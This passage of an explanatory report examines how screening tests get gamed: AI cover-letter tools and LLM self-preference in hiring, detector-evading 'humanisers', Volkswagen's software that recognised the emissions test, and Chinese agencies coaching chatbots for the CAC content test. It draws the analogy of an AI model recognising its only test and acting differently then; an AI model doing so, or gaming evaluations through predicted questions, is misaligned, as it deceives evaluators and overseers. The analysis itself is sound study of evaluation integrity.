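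AI writing tools are the newest product. In April 2023 Freelancer.com, which also ranks applicants for employers, added an "AI Bid Writer" to its memberships costing $8.95 a month or more. One click produces a cover letter for a particular job, and employers can't see who used it. The ranking depends mostly on work history and reviews and ignores the letter, so the tool could influence only how employers themselves judge the letter.

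*Navigating Automated Hiring* (Armstrong and Metaxa, 2025) surveyed 448 computer science students at three universities in Philadelphia about how they dealt with automated hiring screens.

| Strategy | Students who used it |
|---|---|
| Practised for online coding tests | 69% |
| Used referrals | 57% |
| Applied to more than 20 companies | 50% |
| Added keywords from the job description | 42% |
| Put their résumé through a scanner | 26% |

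Among those looking for work, only higher family income and a larger share of applications with a referral were associated with a better chance of a job offer. Keywords, scanners, coding practice and mass applications made no significant difference. A referral can let an applicant skip the automated screen, so the strategy most clearly linked to success may have been avoiding the screen.

The survey can't show that the other strategies are useless. Only 250 students gave their family's income, many may have received offers after they answered, and the result for referrals was barely significant (p = 0.041) and came from testing many strategies. But the survey suggests why applicants might turn to a coach. About 77% didn't know how employers had used their data and 83% had received no feedback, so few could learn from their own applications what the screens rewarded.

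### Whether writing help hides ability or reveals it

*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) distinguishes two reasons why employers might prefer well-written résumés. On the "signalling view", good writing is evidence of ability, and helping everyone write well destroys that evidence. On the "clarity view", good writing makes an applicant's real qualifications easier to see, so help leads employers to make better choices.

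In the summer of 2021 the researchers ran an experiment on 480,948 people who were registering with an online labour market. Half of them, chosen at random, received software that underlined errors and suggested corrections but didn't write the text for them. Among the 194,700 whose profiles contained some writing and were approved by the platform, 3.34% of those with the software found work within about a month, compared with 3.09% of the rest, a relative rise of 8% (95% confidence interval 3% to 13%). Employers later rated the two groups almost identically, at 8.84 and 8.835 out of 10. This favours the clarity view, since employers misled by polished writing should have given the group with the software lower ratings.

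The ratings are weaker evidence than they look because the extra hires made up only about one in 14 of the treated group's hires. If employers had rated those people a full point lower, the group's average would have fallen by about 0.07 and stayed within the reported confidence interval of 8.74 to 8.94. Van Inwegen and colleagues are more confident, and calculate that they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the extra hires were 0.2 standard deviations worse.

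Software that writes the whole application may instead make employers give less weight to how well an application fits the job. Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com and 2.7 million applications for them, from 2021 to 2024. They had a language model grade a large sample of the applications on how well each fitted its job advertisement, with extra weight on signs that the applicant had read the advertisement and understood the task. Before ChatGPT, when bids ranged from $30 to $250, an application one standard deviation better on this scale helped the applicant as much as bidding $26 less. By the spring of 2024, it helped as much as bidding about $15 less.

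Employers had reason to value these letters, because applicants who spent longer on an application wrote a better-fitting one, and those who put in more effort were more likely to complete the job successfully. Among applications written with the AI Bid Writer, more time went with a worse fit. Fit also stopped predicting whether the people employers chose would complete the job.

This result is compatible with the earlier experiment. Galdin and Silbert found that before ChatGPT, employers paid for evidence that a letter had been written for their job, but showed no significant willingness to pay for general qualities such as clean grammar and a professional tone. A spelling checker improves those general qualities, but the applicant still has to read the advertisement to tailor the letter. An AI letter-writer can make the letter look tailored, which is the quality employers had found informative.

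Galdin and Silbert estimated the damage by removing written applications from their model of the market before ChatGPT. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. The simulation assumes that letters carry no information, but employers in 2024 still gave them some weight.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of the AI Bid Writer more directly, using 5.8 million applications for web-programming and internet-marketing jobs. They measured how closely each letter's wording matched the job advertisement, and compared workers whose memberships included the tool with those whose memberships didn't, before and after the launch. Using the tool raised the match by 1.31 standard deviations. They also estimated that access to it made employers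 about 5% more likely to get in touch, but this estimate did not hold up in their robustness checks.

Across the market, the link between a well-matched letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52%, and the link with a job offer disappeared. The link with replies weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Applicants who still wrote each letter by hand lost over a third of the reward for doing so, because employers couldn't tell which letters had been written with the tool. GPT-4 had come out a month before the tool, so other AI software may account for some of the change.

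Employers began to rely more on evidence that is harder to produce on demand. The link between a worker's reputation score and whether they got a reply grew by 22%, which favours established workers over newcomers. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs, though they followed the market for only about five months after the launch.

### Language models as readers

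When a language model does the screening, AI writing may help for another reason. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before such models were common. They removed the opening summary from each and had several models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, write a new one from the rest of the résumé. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one for the same person, presented in random order.

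The researchers measured bias as the difference between how often a model picked its own version and how often it picked the other, after adjusting for features of the writing such as length, tone and complexity. The bias was 67% to 82% for the major models, so they picked their own version roughly 84 to 91 times in 100. Preferences between models were less consistent. For example, DeepSeek-V3 strongly preferred its own summaries to those of Meta's LLaMA, but GPT-4o showed no steady preference for its own work over other models'.

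In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their résumés with the same model the employer used for screening were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own. An applicant who knew which model an employer used could get this advantage from an ordinary chatbot, without paying a specialist. Telling the screening model to ignore where a text came from, or combining its votes with those of smaller models, reduced this bias by 17% to 63%.

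The size of the effect in real hiring is uncertain. The models had only two summaries of the same person to compare, so they could judge only the writing. In a real screen, a model compares different people and can see their work histories. Newer models may also behave differently. In the shopping experiment described earlier, Claude Sonnet 5.5 most often ranked the plain product description first.

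Employers who distrust AI writing can run applications through detectors, and this has created a market for "humanisers", paid programs that rewrite AI text until detectors no longer flag it. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), the economists Jabarian and Imas found that in most kinds of writing, the detector GPTZero missed around half or more of the AI text rewritten by a humaniser called StealthGPT. Another detector, Pangram, missed much less. An employer with a weak detector will therefore mostly catch applicants who used AI without paying for a humaniser, and will also wrongly flag some who wrote their applications themselves.

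### The best possible screen when applicants have AI

Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, ask how an employer should use written applications when some people can improve theirs much more cheaply than others. Each applicant in their model has three characteristics:

- $z$, observable quality, which the employer reads from credentials and work history.
- $x$, hidden quality, which also affects how well the applicant would do the job.
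- $\theta$, the ability to manipulate, which makes a good application cheaper to produce but has no effect on the job.

The applicant submits a "report" $r$ about $x$, such as a cover letter or a take-home assignment. Reporting $x$ or less is free, and exaggerating costs

$$c\left(\frac{\max(r-x,\,0)}{\theta}\right),$$

where $c$ starts at zero and rises ever more steeply. Getting the job is worth 1. The employer has a fixed share of applicants to hire and announces a rule based on $z$ and $r$, and applicants respond. Qian and Yu judge each rule by the value of the people hired minus what applicants spend on exaggeration.

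If $c(u)=u^2$, an applicant is willing to meet a required report $r$ whenever $x+\theta \ge r$, so the requirement selects on the sum of hidden quality and manipulation. The results below are for a group of applicants who have the same $z$, with hidden quality running from 0 to 10 and $\theta$ spread evenly over its range. The employer sets the requirement so that someone of average quality has an even chance of passing.

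| Range of $\theta$ | Required report | Chance of passing if $x=2$ | Chance of passing if $x=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 10 | 20% | 80% |
| 0 to 100 | 55 | 47% | 53% |
| 0 to 1,000 | 505 | 49.7% | 50.3% |

Qian and Yu's main theorem is that this happens under every possible rule, including rules with many thresholds or random admission. As $\theta$ becomes more spread out among applicants with the same $z$, the gain from using reports shrinks to zero, and the best screen selects almost exactly the people it would have selected using $z$ alone. They call this "strategic feature collapse". Earlier work had reached a similar conclusion only for simple weighted scores.

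A general rise in $\theta$ does not have this effect. If $\theta$ ran from 100 to 110 instead of 0 to 10, the employer could raise the requirement from 10 to 110 and admit the same people, much as the owner in the first example raised the cut-off from 60 to 70.

While the spread is still finite, reports keep some value, and a "dual-track" rule captures nearly all of it. The employer admits people with high $z$ without asking for a report. Some of those below the cut-off may then try to meet a very demanding requirement. In the example with $\theta$ between 0 and 100, the employer could ask for 108. Nobody with hidden quality below 8 would find it worthwhile to report that, however skilled at manipulation. Only about two applicants in a thousand would pass, but all of them would be good. They would also spend almost the whole value of the job on getting it, so the second track is worthwhile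 only if they are much better than the people they displace. The second track also depends on $\theta$ having a known upper limit.

An employer that ignores applicants' costs has no reason to stop asking for reports that have become useless. Qian and Yu construct a case in which the employer hires exactly the people it would have chosen based on $z$, yet makes them spend nearly everything the job is worth on their applications.

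The theorem depends on $\theta$ spreading out, but evidence from Freelancer.com partly suggests the opposite. The AI Bid Writer most helped workers whose letters had been least tailored, so it narrowed differences between applicants. Letters still lost much of their value there, perhaps because they have a maximum quality that the model leaves out. In the model, reports can rise without limit, so the employer can always ask for more, but a cover letter can't be more than perfectly suited to the advertisement. Once everyone can easily get close to that, letters stop separating applicants, even if all have the same $\theta$.

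Qian and Yu also assume that, among people with the same $z$, skill at manipulation is unrelated to hidden quality. This is plausible for their example of surgeons, whose skill at polishing a résumé with AI need not reflect their surgical skill, but it is doubtful for programmers who will use AI all day at work. If the weakest applicants gain most from AI, reports could be even less informative than the model predicts.

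The last important assumption is that applicants can't change $z$. But records of past behaviour can be bought too, as rented credit histories show. Even a genuine record may reveal little about ability. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics accounted for only about 3% of the variation in ability among Freelancer.com's coders, and 71% of the workers in their earlier sample had never won a job on the site. When applicants can manipulate their reports, choosing on $z$ may be the best an employer can do, but it may still work poorly.

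Employers can instead look for evidence that AI can't easily supply. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) argues that tests of routine tasks will stop separating candidates, and that employers should give more weight to creative work. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, considers supervised work trials and, unlike the models discussed so far, includes a seller of help that chooses its own product and prices. The applicants have either high or low ability, and the seller can't tell which.

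When applications still reveal ability, stronger applicants buy the seller's tool. The seller can still profit by making the tool better for weaker applicants. When weaker applicants can imitate them more easily, stronger applicants have to produce something more impressive to stand out, and they buy more help to do it. Employers learn nothing extra from this, and the additional effort can outweigh the work that AI saves. When strong and weak applicants submit the same material, the weaker ones buy help, and the seller may charge them less for each use than its computing costs and recover the money through a membership fee.

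A modest increase in supervised trials can leave employers knowing less about applicants, because it becomes more worthwhile for the seller to help weaker applicants blend in than to help stronger ones stand out. If the trials are long enough to deter imitation by themselves, stronger applicants no longer need AI to prove their ability. Vaccari derives these results mathematically and doesn't test them on data from real sellers.

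## Engineering contractors and vehicle emissions tests

A new car model has to pass an emissions test before its maker may sell it in the United States or Europe. Regulators want to know how much the car will pollute on the road, but for decades they measured the exhaust only in a laboratory. Volkswagen and its contractors built diesel cars whose software recognised the laboratory test and fully ran the emission controls only during the test. The rules of the test were public, so the contractors did not have to work out a secret formula, and what they sold was the engineering that let a polluting car pass.

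### How the software recognised the laboratory

For the test, the car stands on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. A driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds, called a driving cycle, while instruments analyse the exhaust. The American cycle FTP-75 imitates a city journey with frequent stops. It lasts 1,877 seconds, covers 17.8 km and averages 34 km/h. Regulators publish the schedule and fix other conditions, such as the temperature, so that every carmaker faces the same test and any laboratory can repeat it. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, points out that publishing these details also lets a manufacturer make the car behave differently during the test. The car can recognise the test because hardly any real journey matches the cycle's distance minute after minute, and nobody needs to steer on rollers.

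A defeat device is a part or program that makes the emission controls less effective in ordinary driving, with a few legal exceptions. In one crude example, General Motors made Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995 that ran on a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on. This cured a stalling problem but raised carbon monoxide emissions above the limit. Laboratories tested cars with the air conditioning off. The company paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

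Volkswagen's device went by the name "acoustic function". Contag and colleagues reconstructed it from engine software and technical documents. The engine's computer recorded $d(t)$, the distance covered $t$ seconds after the car first exceeded a set speed, and compared it with stored pairs of limits:

$$d_{\text{lower}}(t) \le d(t) \le d_{\text{upper}}(t).$$

Each pair of limits followed one or more official cycles. If the car went outside a pair even once, the software ruled out those cycles for the rest of the journey. When it had ruled out every pair, it switched to its road settings. The earliest versions had no such limits, and later ones had seven pairs and then ten. Three of the ten were loose, so they had an extra check. Turning the steering wheel more than 20 degrees for about a second also ruled out a test. Temperature could have served the same purpose, but one version allowed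 coolant temperatures from −50 to 140 °C, which excluded almost nothing.

Volkswagen had reasons not to leave the emissions controls on. The controls reduced nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that damage the lungs. One type stored NOx and had to burn extra fuel every few minutes to clear itself, which produced soot and put more load on the soot filter. Larger engines sprayed a urea solution into the exhaust. Using less of it allowed a smaller tank, more luggage space and longer intervals between services.

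At first the software assumed that a test was under way until the driving ruled one out. This default was safer for Volkswagen, which could have lost the approval if the software failed to recognise a real test. But according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with Volkswagen, hardware began to fail in some cars around 2012, and engineers suspected that these cars were spending too long in test mode on the road. They made the cars start in road mode instead and activated the steering check to recognise tests more reliably. Volkswagen later installed this version in customers' cars during maintenance and told regulators and owners that it was an improvement.

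### How road measurements exposed it

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads, for about $69,000 according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). The team fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them on five routes in California, through cities, along motorways and up and down a mountain. California's regulator also tested two of the cars in its laboratory. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) reported the results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*.

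| Car | NOx in the laboratory | NOx on the road |
|---|---|---|
| A | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not tested | At or below the limit, but about 10 times it on the mountain route |

Car A therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. The road tests began with a warm engine, which should lower NOx, so a cold engine couldn't explain the difference. Car B averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 km, but it could run cleanly on a road, staying below the limit while cruising steadily on flat stretches. Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three cars. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two worst as Volkswagens.

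The measurements showed a discrepancy but not its cause, and for more than a year Volkswagen blamed driving patterns and technical faults and offered regulators fixes. It later admitted in the plea agreement that it had done this while its supervisors decided to conceal the device. Regulators asked increasingly specific questions, ran further tests and threatened not to approve the 2016 models. In August 2015 an employee disobeyed instructions and told California's regulator that some cars treated their emissions differently on the dynamometer. Volkswagen admitted to the device two weeks later. According to the agreement, the highest road readings were about 40 times the limit.

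Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty over about 590,000 cars, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. v. Volkswagen, 16-CR-20394*. Two employees received prison sentences of 40 and 84 months.

### What IAV and Bosch supplied

IAV is an engineering company in Berlin. Volkswagen owned half of it and was its largest customer. In its *Plea Agreement* with the U.S. Department of Justice, IAV accepted that a Volkswagen employee asked one of its engineers in November 2006 to help design the defeat device, and that the engineer agreed. IAV prepared the documents for changing the acoustic function, and its engineers tested the software on drives in the United States. By 2008 at the latest, an IAV manager knew what the software was for. He told his staff to continue and to send Volkswagen's requests through him. The software went into about 335,000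 cars.

IAV pleaded guilty to conspiracy and was sentenced to a $35 million fine and two years' probation under an independent monitor. Prosecutors described its role as minor but calculated that sentencing guidelines called for a fine of at least $58 million. They settled for less because a larger fine might have put the company out of business. In 2021 IAV accepted a further €10 million fine in Germany for supervisory failures.

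Volkswagen's engineers had borrowed the idea from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, not from IAV. Some of the engineers objected in 2006, but a supervisor told them to go ahead and, in effect, not to get caught. IAV was in a poor position to refuse because it depended on Volkswagen as both owner and customer.

Bosch made the engine computers. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch had also written the code for Volkswagen's device and for a different, timer-based one in the Fiat 500X, and that the carmakers had then enabled both. They worked partly from documents bearing Bosch's copyright that car enthusiasts had traded online. They couldn't be certain the documents were authentic, but the key parts matched the software in the cars. Their findings are consistent with IAV's plea if IAV drafted the changes and Bosch programmed them.

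Prosecutors in Stuttgart reached a milder conclusion, fining Bosch €90 million in 2019 for negligence in quality control. In their view, employees of the carmakers had taken the initiative, according to DW's *Bosch pays 90-million-euro fine over diesel scandal* (2019). From 2008, Bosch had delivered about 17 million control units, some of which contained illegal software. Only €2 million of the fine was a penalty, according to *Germany fines Bosch over 'dieselgate' role* (2019). The other €88 million was the estimated economic benefit to Bosch, or about €5 per unit delivered. Like a tradeline broker, a supplier with many customers can develop a technique once and spread the cost among them.

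### Lawful tuning and the carbon dioxide gap

American law allowed emission controls that respond to speed or temperature if the carmaker declared each one and justified it, for instance as protection against engine damage. Volkswagen concealed a control that it could not have justified.

Carmakers can also design and prepare a car to suit the test without concealing anything. They can choose gear ratios for the speeds in the test cycle, or test at whichever end of the permitted temperature range gives the better result. A system that stops the engine when the car is stationary really does save fuel in town, but it saves more in a cycle with long stops than on an open road. A car tuned this way uses the same controls on the road as in the test, but its official figure is too low because the test conditions favour it.

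The effect shows up in carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions, which rise in proportion to the fuel a car burns. *From Laboratory to Road*, a series of ICCT reports, compared official CO2 values in Europe with fuel records from drivers, leasing companies and car magazines. According to the Global Fuel Economy Initiative's summary of the 2015 edition, new cars emitted 8% more CO2 on the road than in the test in 2001, and 38% more in 2014. The 2017 edition put the gap at 42%, the highest yet.

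A widening gap can look like a fall in emissions. If a car's road emissions were the same in both years, the growth from 8% to 38% would have lowered its official value by 22%, since 1.08 / 1.38 is about 0.78. Carmakers weren't responsible for the whole gap. The review *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe*, which found a difference of 30% to 40%, confirms that driving style, traffic and a car's equipment have a large influence. But drivers and traffic would have had to change a great deal after 2001 to explain the gap's growth.

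### What the remedies achieved

Measuring emissions outside the test conditions revealed both the fraud and the lawful gap, and showed how large each was. Repeating the laboratory test more carefully would have revealed neither, because the cars really did produce the recorded results there. Reading the software also helps. Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searched 926 versions of engine software and found a potential defeat device in 406 of them. But the program looked for a design they already knew, and code alone doesn't show how much a car emits.

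From September 2017, new car models in Europe had to pass an on-road test for NOx as well as the laboratory test to be approved. Experts were already preparing the on-road test before the scandal, and some of them supplied data for an ICCT (2014) study of 15 diesel cars on 97 trips. The rules at first allowed NOx emissions on the road to be 2.1 times the laboratory limit, reduced to 1.43 times from 2020. The on-road test has its own limits on temperature, altitude and driving style, but no fixed schedule of speeds for software to recognise. Roadside sensors have since measured much lower NOx from diesel cars approved under these rules than from earlier ones.

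The on-road limit didn't apply to CO2, for which Europe relied on a new laboratory cycle, the WLTP. It is longer and faster than the old cycle, the NEDC, and became compulsory for new models in September 2017 and for nearly all new cars a year later. CleanTechnica (2017) reported that the ICCT expected the WLTP to halve the gap between laboratory and real-world CO2 emissions but warned that it contained new loopholes.

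At first the WLTP brought official CO2 values closer to emissions on the road. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge, 2024) compared cars approved under the two cycles in 2018. It found a gap of 33% under the old cycle and 8% under the new one, according to newmobility.news (2024). By 2022 official values had fallen by another 7.3%, but emissions on the road had fallen by only 2.3%, which widened the gap to about 14%. In the Netherlands, the research institute TNO (2023) found in refuelling data that only half of the change in official values had appeared on the road. Carmakers could therefore still lower the official figures under the new cycle without lowering real emissions to match.

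Checks on cars already in use guard against specially prepared test vehicles. According to Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*, these checks are one difference between Europe and the United States, where the gap between official and real-world fuel consumption grew much more slowly. The two regions also calculated their official figures differently, so the comparison can't show how much the checks contributed. A check that repeats the published test cycle also doesn't catch a defeat device. For example, the Volkswagens in the West Virginia study passed in California's laboratory after they had already covered thousands of miles.

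European carmakers chose and paid the technical services, the companies that ran approval tests for national authorities, which raises the question of who should pay testers. But even an independent and scrupulous technical service would have passed the Volkswagens if it had tested them only in the laboratory. An honest evaluator would have the same problem if an AI model could recognise its only test.

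Since 2021, new cars in the European Union have carried meters that record their fuel use, so regulators no longer depend on drivers who volunteer their records. In the first large set of results, which covered cars registered in 2021, petrol cars emitted 23.7% more CO2 than their official values and diesel cars 18.1% more, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*. These figures are higher than the ICCT's 14%, perhaps because people who log their own fuel use also drive more economically. The European Commission still considered the gap about half as large as under the old test cycle. The European Environment Agency now publishes readings from 58 manufacturers' cars registered between 2021 and 2024.

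Plug-in hybrids, which can run on a charged battery or on petrol, did far worse. They emitted 3.5 times their official values, or about 100 grams more per kilometre, according to CarExpert's *The green tech that's more than three times dirtier*. That implies an official figure of about 40 grams and a real one of about 140, only 23% below conventional cars. The official figure assumes that owners charge the battery often, and many don't. A carmaker could therefore get a very low official value for a car that could run on electricity, whether or not anyone plugged it in. The European Union has since reduced the share of electric driving that the test assumes, for new models from 2025 and again from 2027.

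## Agencies that prepare chatbots for China's content test

A company must get government approval before it can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. In December 2025, Stu Woo of The Wall Street Journal reported that specialised agencies had sprung up to help AI companies pass the required content test. 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025) quotes a passage in which his sources compared the preparation to studying for the SAT. These agencies are the most direct known case of paid outsiders coaching AI models to pass an official screen.

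The test covers what most countries would consider safety problems, such as answers that expose personal information. It also measures how closely a chatbot follows the Chinese state's rules on political content. A chatbot can raise its score by refusing to explain what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, but refusing doesn't make it safer or more truthful.

### Who files and who does the testing

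Under rules issued in July 2023, a generative AI service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" must undergo a safety assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice, the rules cover most public chatbots.

Guangzhou's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for companies, describes the steps. The company collects a form from its provincial cyberspace office, does its own assessment of the model, and submits a safety report, a list of blocked keywords and its own test questions. It also supplies accounts through which officials can try the chatbot with and without its added moderation rules. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company revises the documents or the model based on the office's feedback and reapplies. After a pass, the national office does its own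 review, and a company that fails there has to start over. A service that only calls a model somebody else has already filed can use a simpler procedure that doesn't require a safety report.

The company's own assessment follows published rules, but the officials' questions are secret. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a July 2024 Financial Times report in which an employee of a Hangzhou company described the official test. A CAC team came to the office and worked in the conference room. The company failed for unclear reasons, asked its peers for advice and passed on its second attempt. The process took months. "It takes a bit of guessing and adjusting," the employee said. Officials also look at training data and safety procedures, according to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*.

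### What the standards require

Companies that filed in 2024 used *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024), a technical document (TC260-003) from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. A national standard based on that document, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has been in force since 1 November 2025 and has the same main figures.

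Both texts list 31 risks. Eight come under "socialist core values", including inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest include copyright infringement, breaches of privacy, and inaccurate answers in sensitive services such as medical information. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated both texts, notes that some of these risks are widely recognised internationally while others are specific to China's censored internet.

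A company should have a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, covering the political and discrimination risks. It can use the list to filter training data and to check answers. It also needs three banks of test questions, updated monthly.

| Bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample tested | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content questions | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
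| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The content questions must include at least 50 on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the others. People mark one sample of the answers and software marks another, and at least 90% of the answers in each sample have to pass. A chatbot that refused everything could probably pass the content test and would certainly pass the refusal test, so companies must also test it on questions it should answer. These cover subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, so a company can't pass by blocking every mention of China.

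Press reports have confused these numbers. The bank of content questions must hold at least 2,000, and a chatbot may answer them if its answers are acceptable. The 95% minimum refusal rate applies to a separate bank of questions to refuse. 9to5Mac combined the two figures, writing that the Chinese version of Apple Intelligence would face 2,000 questions and had to refuse at least 95% of them. The Journal's passage contains both figures without connecting them. The 5% limit on refusals covers only questions a model ought to answer, but the Financial Times reported that it covered all questions put to the model.

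Another Journal report, from July 2024, gives figures at least ten times the standards' minimums. According to the extract in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, the CAC required companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline. About half of the questions to be declined concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The standards set only lower limits, so these figures don't contradict them. The likeliest explanation is that officials expected more than the minimum. In the 2024 document, the sizes of the question banks are recommendations and the pass rates are obligations.

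In the published part of the test, the company writes the questions and marks the answers. The national standard suggests that companies use a bank of risky questions to optimise the model and then test it again, and it doesn't require them to keep that bank separate from the one used for the assessment. In an AI benchmark this would be contamination, but the standard recommends it as a way to make the model comply. A high score on the company's own questions is therefore weak evidence of how the model would answer others, so the officials' secret questions have to serve as the main held-out test.

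### What the agencies sell

TC260-003 itself allows companies to pay an outside firm to carry out the assessment. *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports quotes of 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (roughly $2,000 to $11,000) for a full filing. Its writer got them by contacting sellers on the shopping site Taobao, posing as a student start-up from Peking University that had adapted Alibaba's Qwen model.

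One seller offered to write the documents in 15 working days, estimated that the official review would take about four months, and promised a full refund if the CAC rejected the application. Other sellers offered to keep revising the documents until they met the requirements. A refund gives an agency a reason to care about approval, though not about how the chatbot behaves afterwards, and a reason to avoid weak applicants. The first sellers ChinaTalk approached asked technical questions about the product and broke off contact when they got no good answers.

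At this end of the market, the agency does more to prepare the applicant than the model. The seller who offered the refund would write the materials but left the client to optimise the model.

Larger firms also work on the chatbot's behaviour. RealAI sells adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad answers, along with content filters and monitoring after launch. BotSmart helps with the filing and tests for "ideological alignment", and it uses its own model to judge other models' answers. Baidu, ByteDance and NetEase have built similar services. Some of this work goes well beyond the content test. For example, the developer Zhipu has used NetEase to check for dangerous capabilities before launch.

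The consultancy 数世咨询 (2025) surveyed vendors that protect AI models and found that compliance was the main driver of their market. Vendors' own figures are less reliable. In a white paper, BotSmart put China's AI safety market at 89 billion yuan in 2024 and 242 billion by 2028, with growth of 22.3% a year. ChinaTalk thought these numbers were inflated. They are also inconsistent, since going from 89 to 242 billion in four years would take growth of about 28% a year.

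A good argument for the agencies is that they help small companies comply. A start-up with five employees faces the same requirements as Alibaba, which has 67 products and algorithms on the CAC's lists. An agency that has prepared many filings can give the start-up a workable keyword list, rules for labelling training data and a complaints procedure, all of which would be hard for a small team to write. The start-up may even recover the fee, because some local governments reward companies that have filed, occasionally with hundreds of thousands of yuan or more. But many of these schemes are competitive or open only to first-time applicants, so a small company can't count on the money.

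Coaching spreads real safeguards to companies that could not have designed them, provided they follow the agency's procedures. If nobody follows the procedures, the agency has helped the client game the test, but the client would submit much the same report either way.

### What it is worth to predict the questions

In their sales pitch, the Taobao sellers implied that they had special knowledge of how the CAC reviews applications and why it rejects them. An agency can learn such things in ordinary ways. Provincial offices tell applicants what to change, and an agency can pool this feedback across its clients. The CAC's lists contain more than 6,000 filings, counting algorithms as well as chatbots. RealAI and NetEase, along with Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, helped draft the 2025 standard, and this work would have taught them how officials think about the rules. There is no public evidence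 that any agency has obtained the officials' questions.

Even a partial prediction would be valuable. Suppose a chatbot refuses 90% of all the prompts it should refuse, and officials test it on 300 random ones with the published pass mark of 95%. (They may use another number or another mark.) It has to refuse at least 285, and the chance of that is

$$\sum_{k=285}^{300}\binom{300}{k}\,0.9^{k}\,0.1^{300-k} \approx 0.0013,$$

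or about one in 800. Now suppose an agency predicts half the questions and trains the chatbot to refuse all of those. Of the other 150, it needs to refuse 135, which is exactly what a chatbot with a 90% rate manages on average. Its chance of passing rises to about 57%.

| Share of questions predicted | Average score | Chance of reaching 95% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.13% |
| A quarter | 92.5% | 5% |
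| Half | 95% | 57% |
| Three quarters | 97.5% | more than 99% |

In every row, the chatbot still refuses only 90% of the prompts that the agency didn't predict. Asking more questions wouldn't solve the problem. With 3,000 questions instead of 300, an uncoached chatbot would have almost no chance of passing, but one whose agency had predicted half of them would still pass about 52% of the time. Officials would do better to write questions that agencies can't predict. Resubmission makes this more important, because a chatbot with a 57% chance of passing on one attempt has an 81% chance of passing at least once in two, if the new questions are as predictable as the old.

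An agency can't get the same result just by making the chatbot more cautious. A chatbot that wrongly refused 10% of the questions it was supposed to answer would also have a one in 800 chance of staying within the 5% limit on a sample of 300.

An agency will find it hard to predict the exact wording of test prompts if the pool is large. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, has built a safety benchmark with 400,000 Chinese prompts, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025). The CAC isn't known to use it, but an agency that had collected 2,000 prompts from a pool of that size would have only 0.5% of them. Topics are much easier to predict, since thousands of prompts may concern the same few forbidden subjects. A chatbot that has learned to avoid a whole subject will also avoid it when ordinary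 users ask. Since the CAC wants to know how the chatbot behaves in service, this kind of coaching is an improvement on the CAC's terms.

### Filters and behaviour after approval

A company can make a chatbot comply by retraining the model or by putting filters around it. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues looked for filters in five popular services in March 2025 and reported the results in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026). They asked each service 80 potentially sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and repeated the whole set five times. They also intercepted the traffic between each service and their browser to see text that the service sent but that did not stay on the screen.

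| Service | Questions blocked at least once, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 |
| Kimi | 117 |
| DeepSeek | 88 |
| Qwen | 62 |
| Doubao | 14 |

The counts leave out refusals by the model itself, so Doubao's low number doesn't mean that it answered freely.

Some filters blocked a question before the model began to answer, and others removed the answer after the model had written it. When the researchers asked Qwen who the leader of China was, it wrote a full reply naming Xi Jinping, which the service then replaced with a warning about inappropriate content. This was probably a question that a chatbot ought to answer, since China's political system is on the list of subjects for the bank of such questions.

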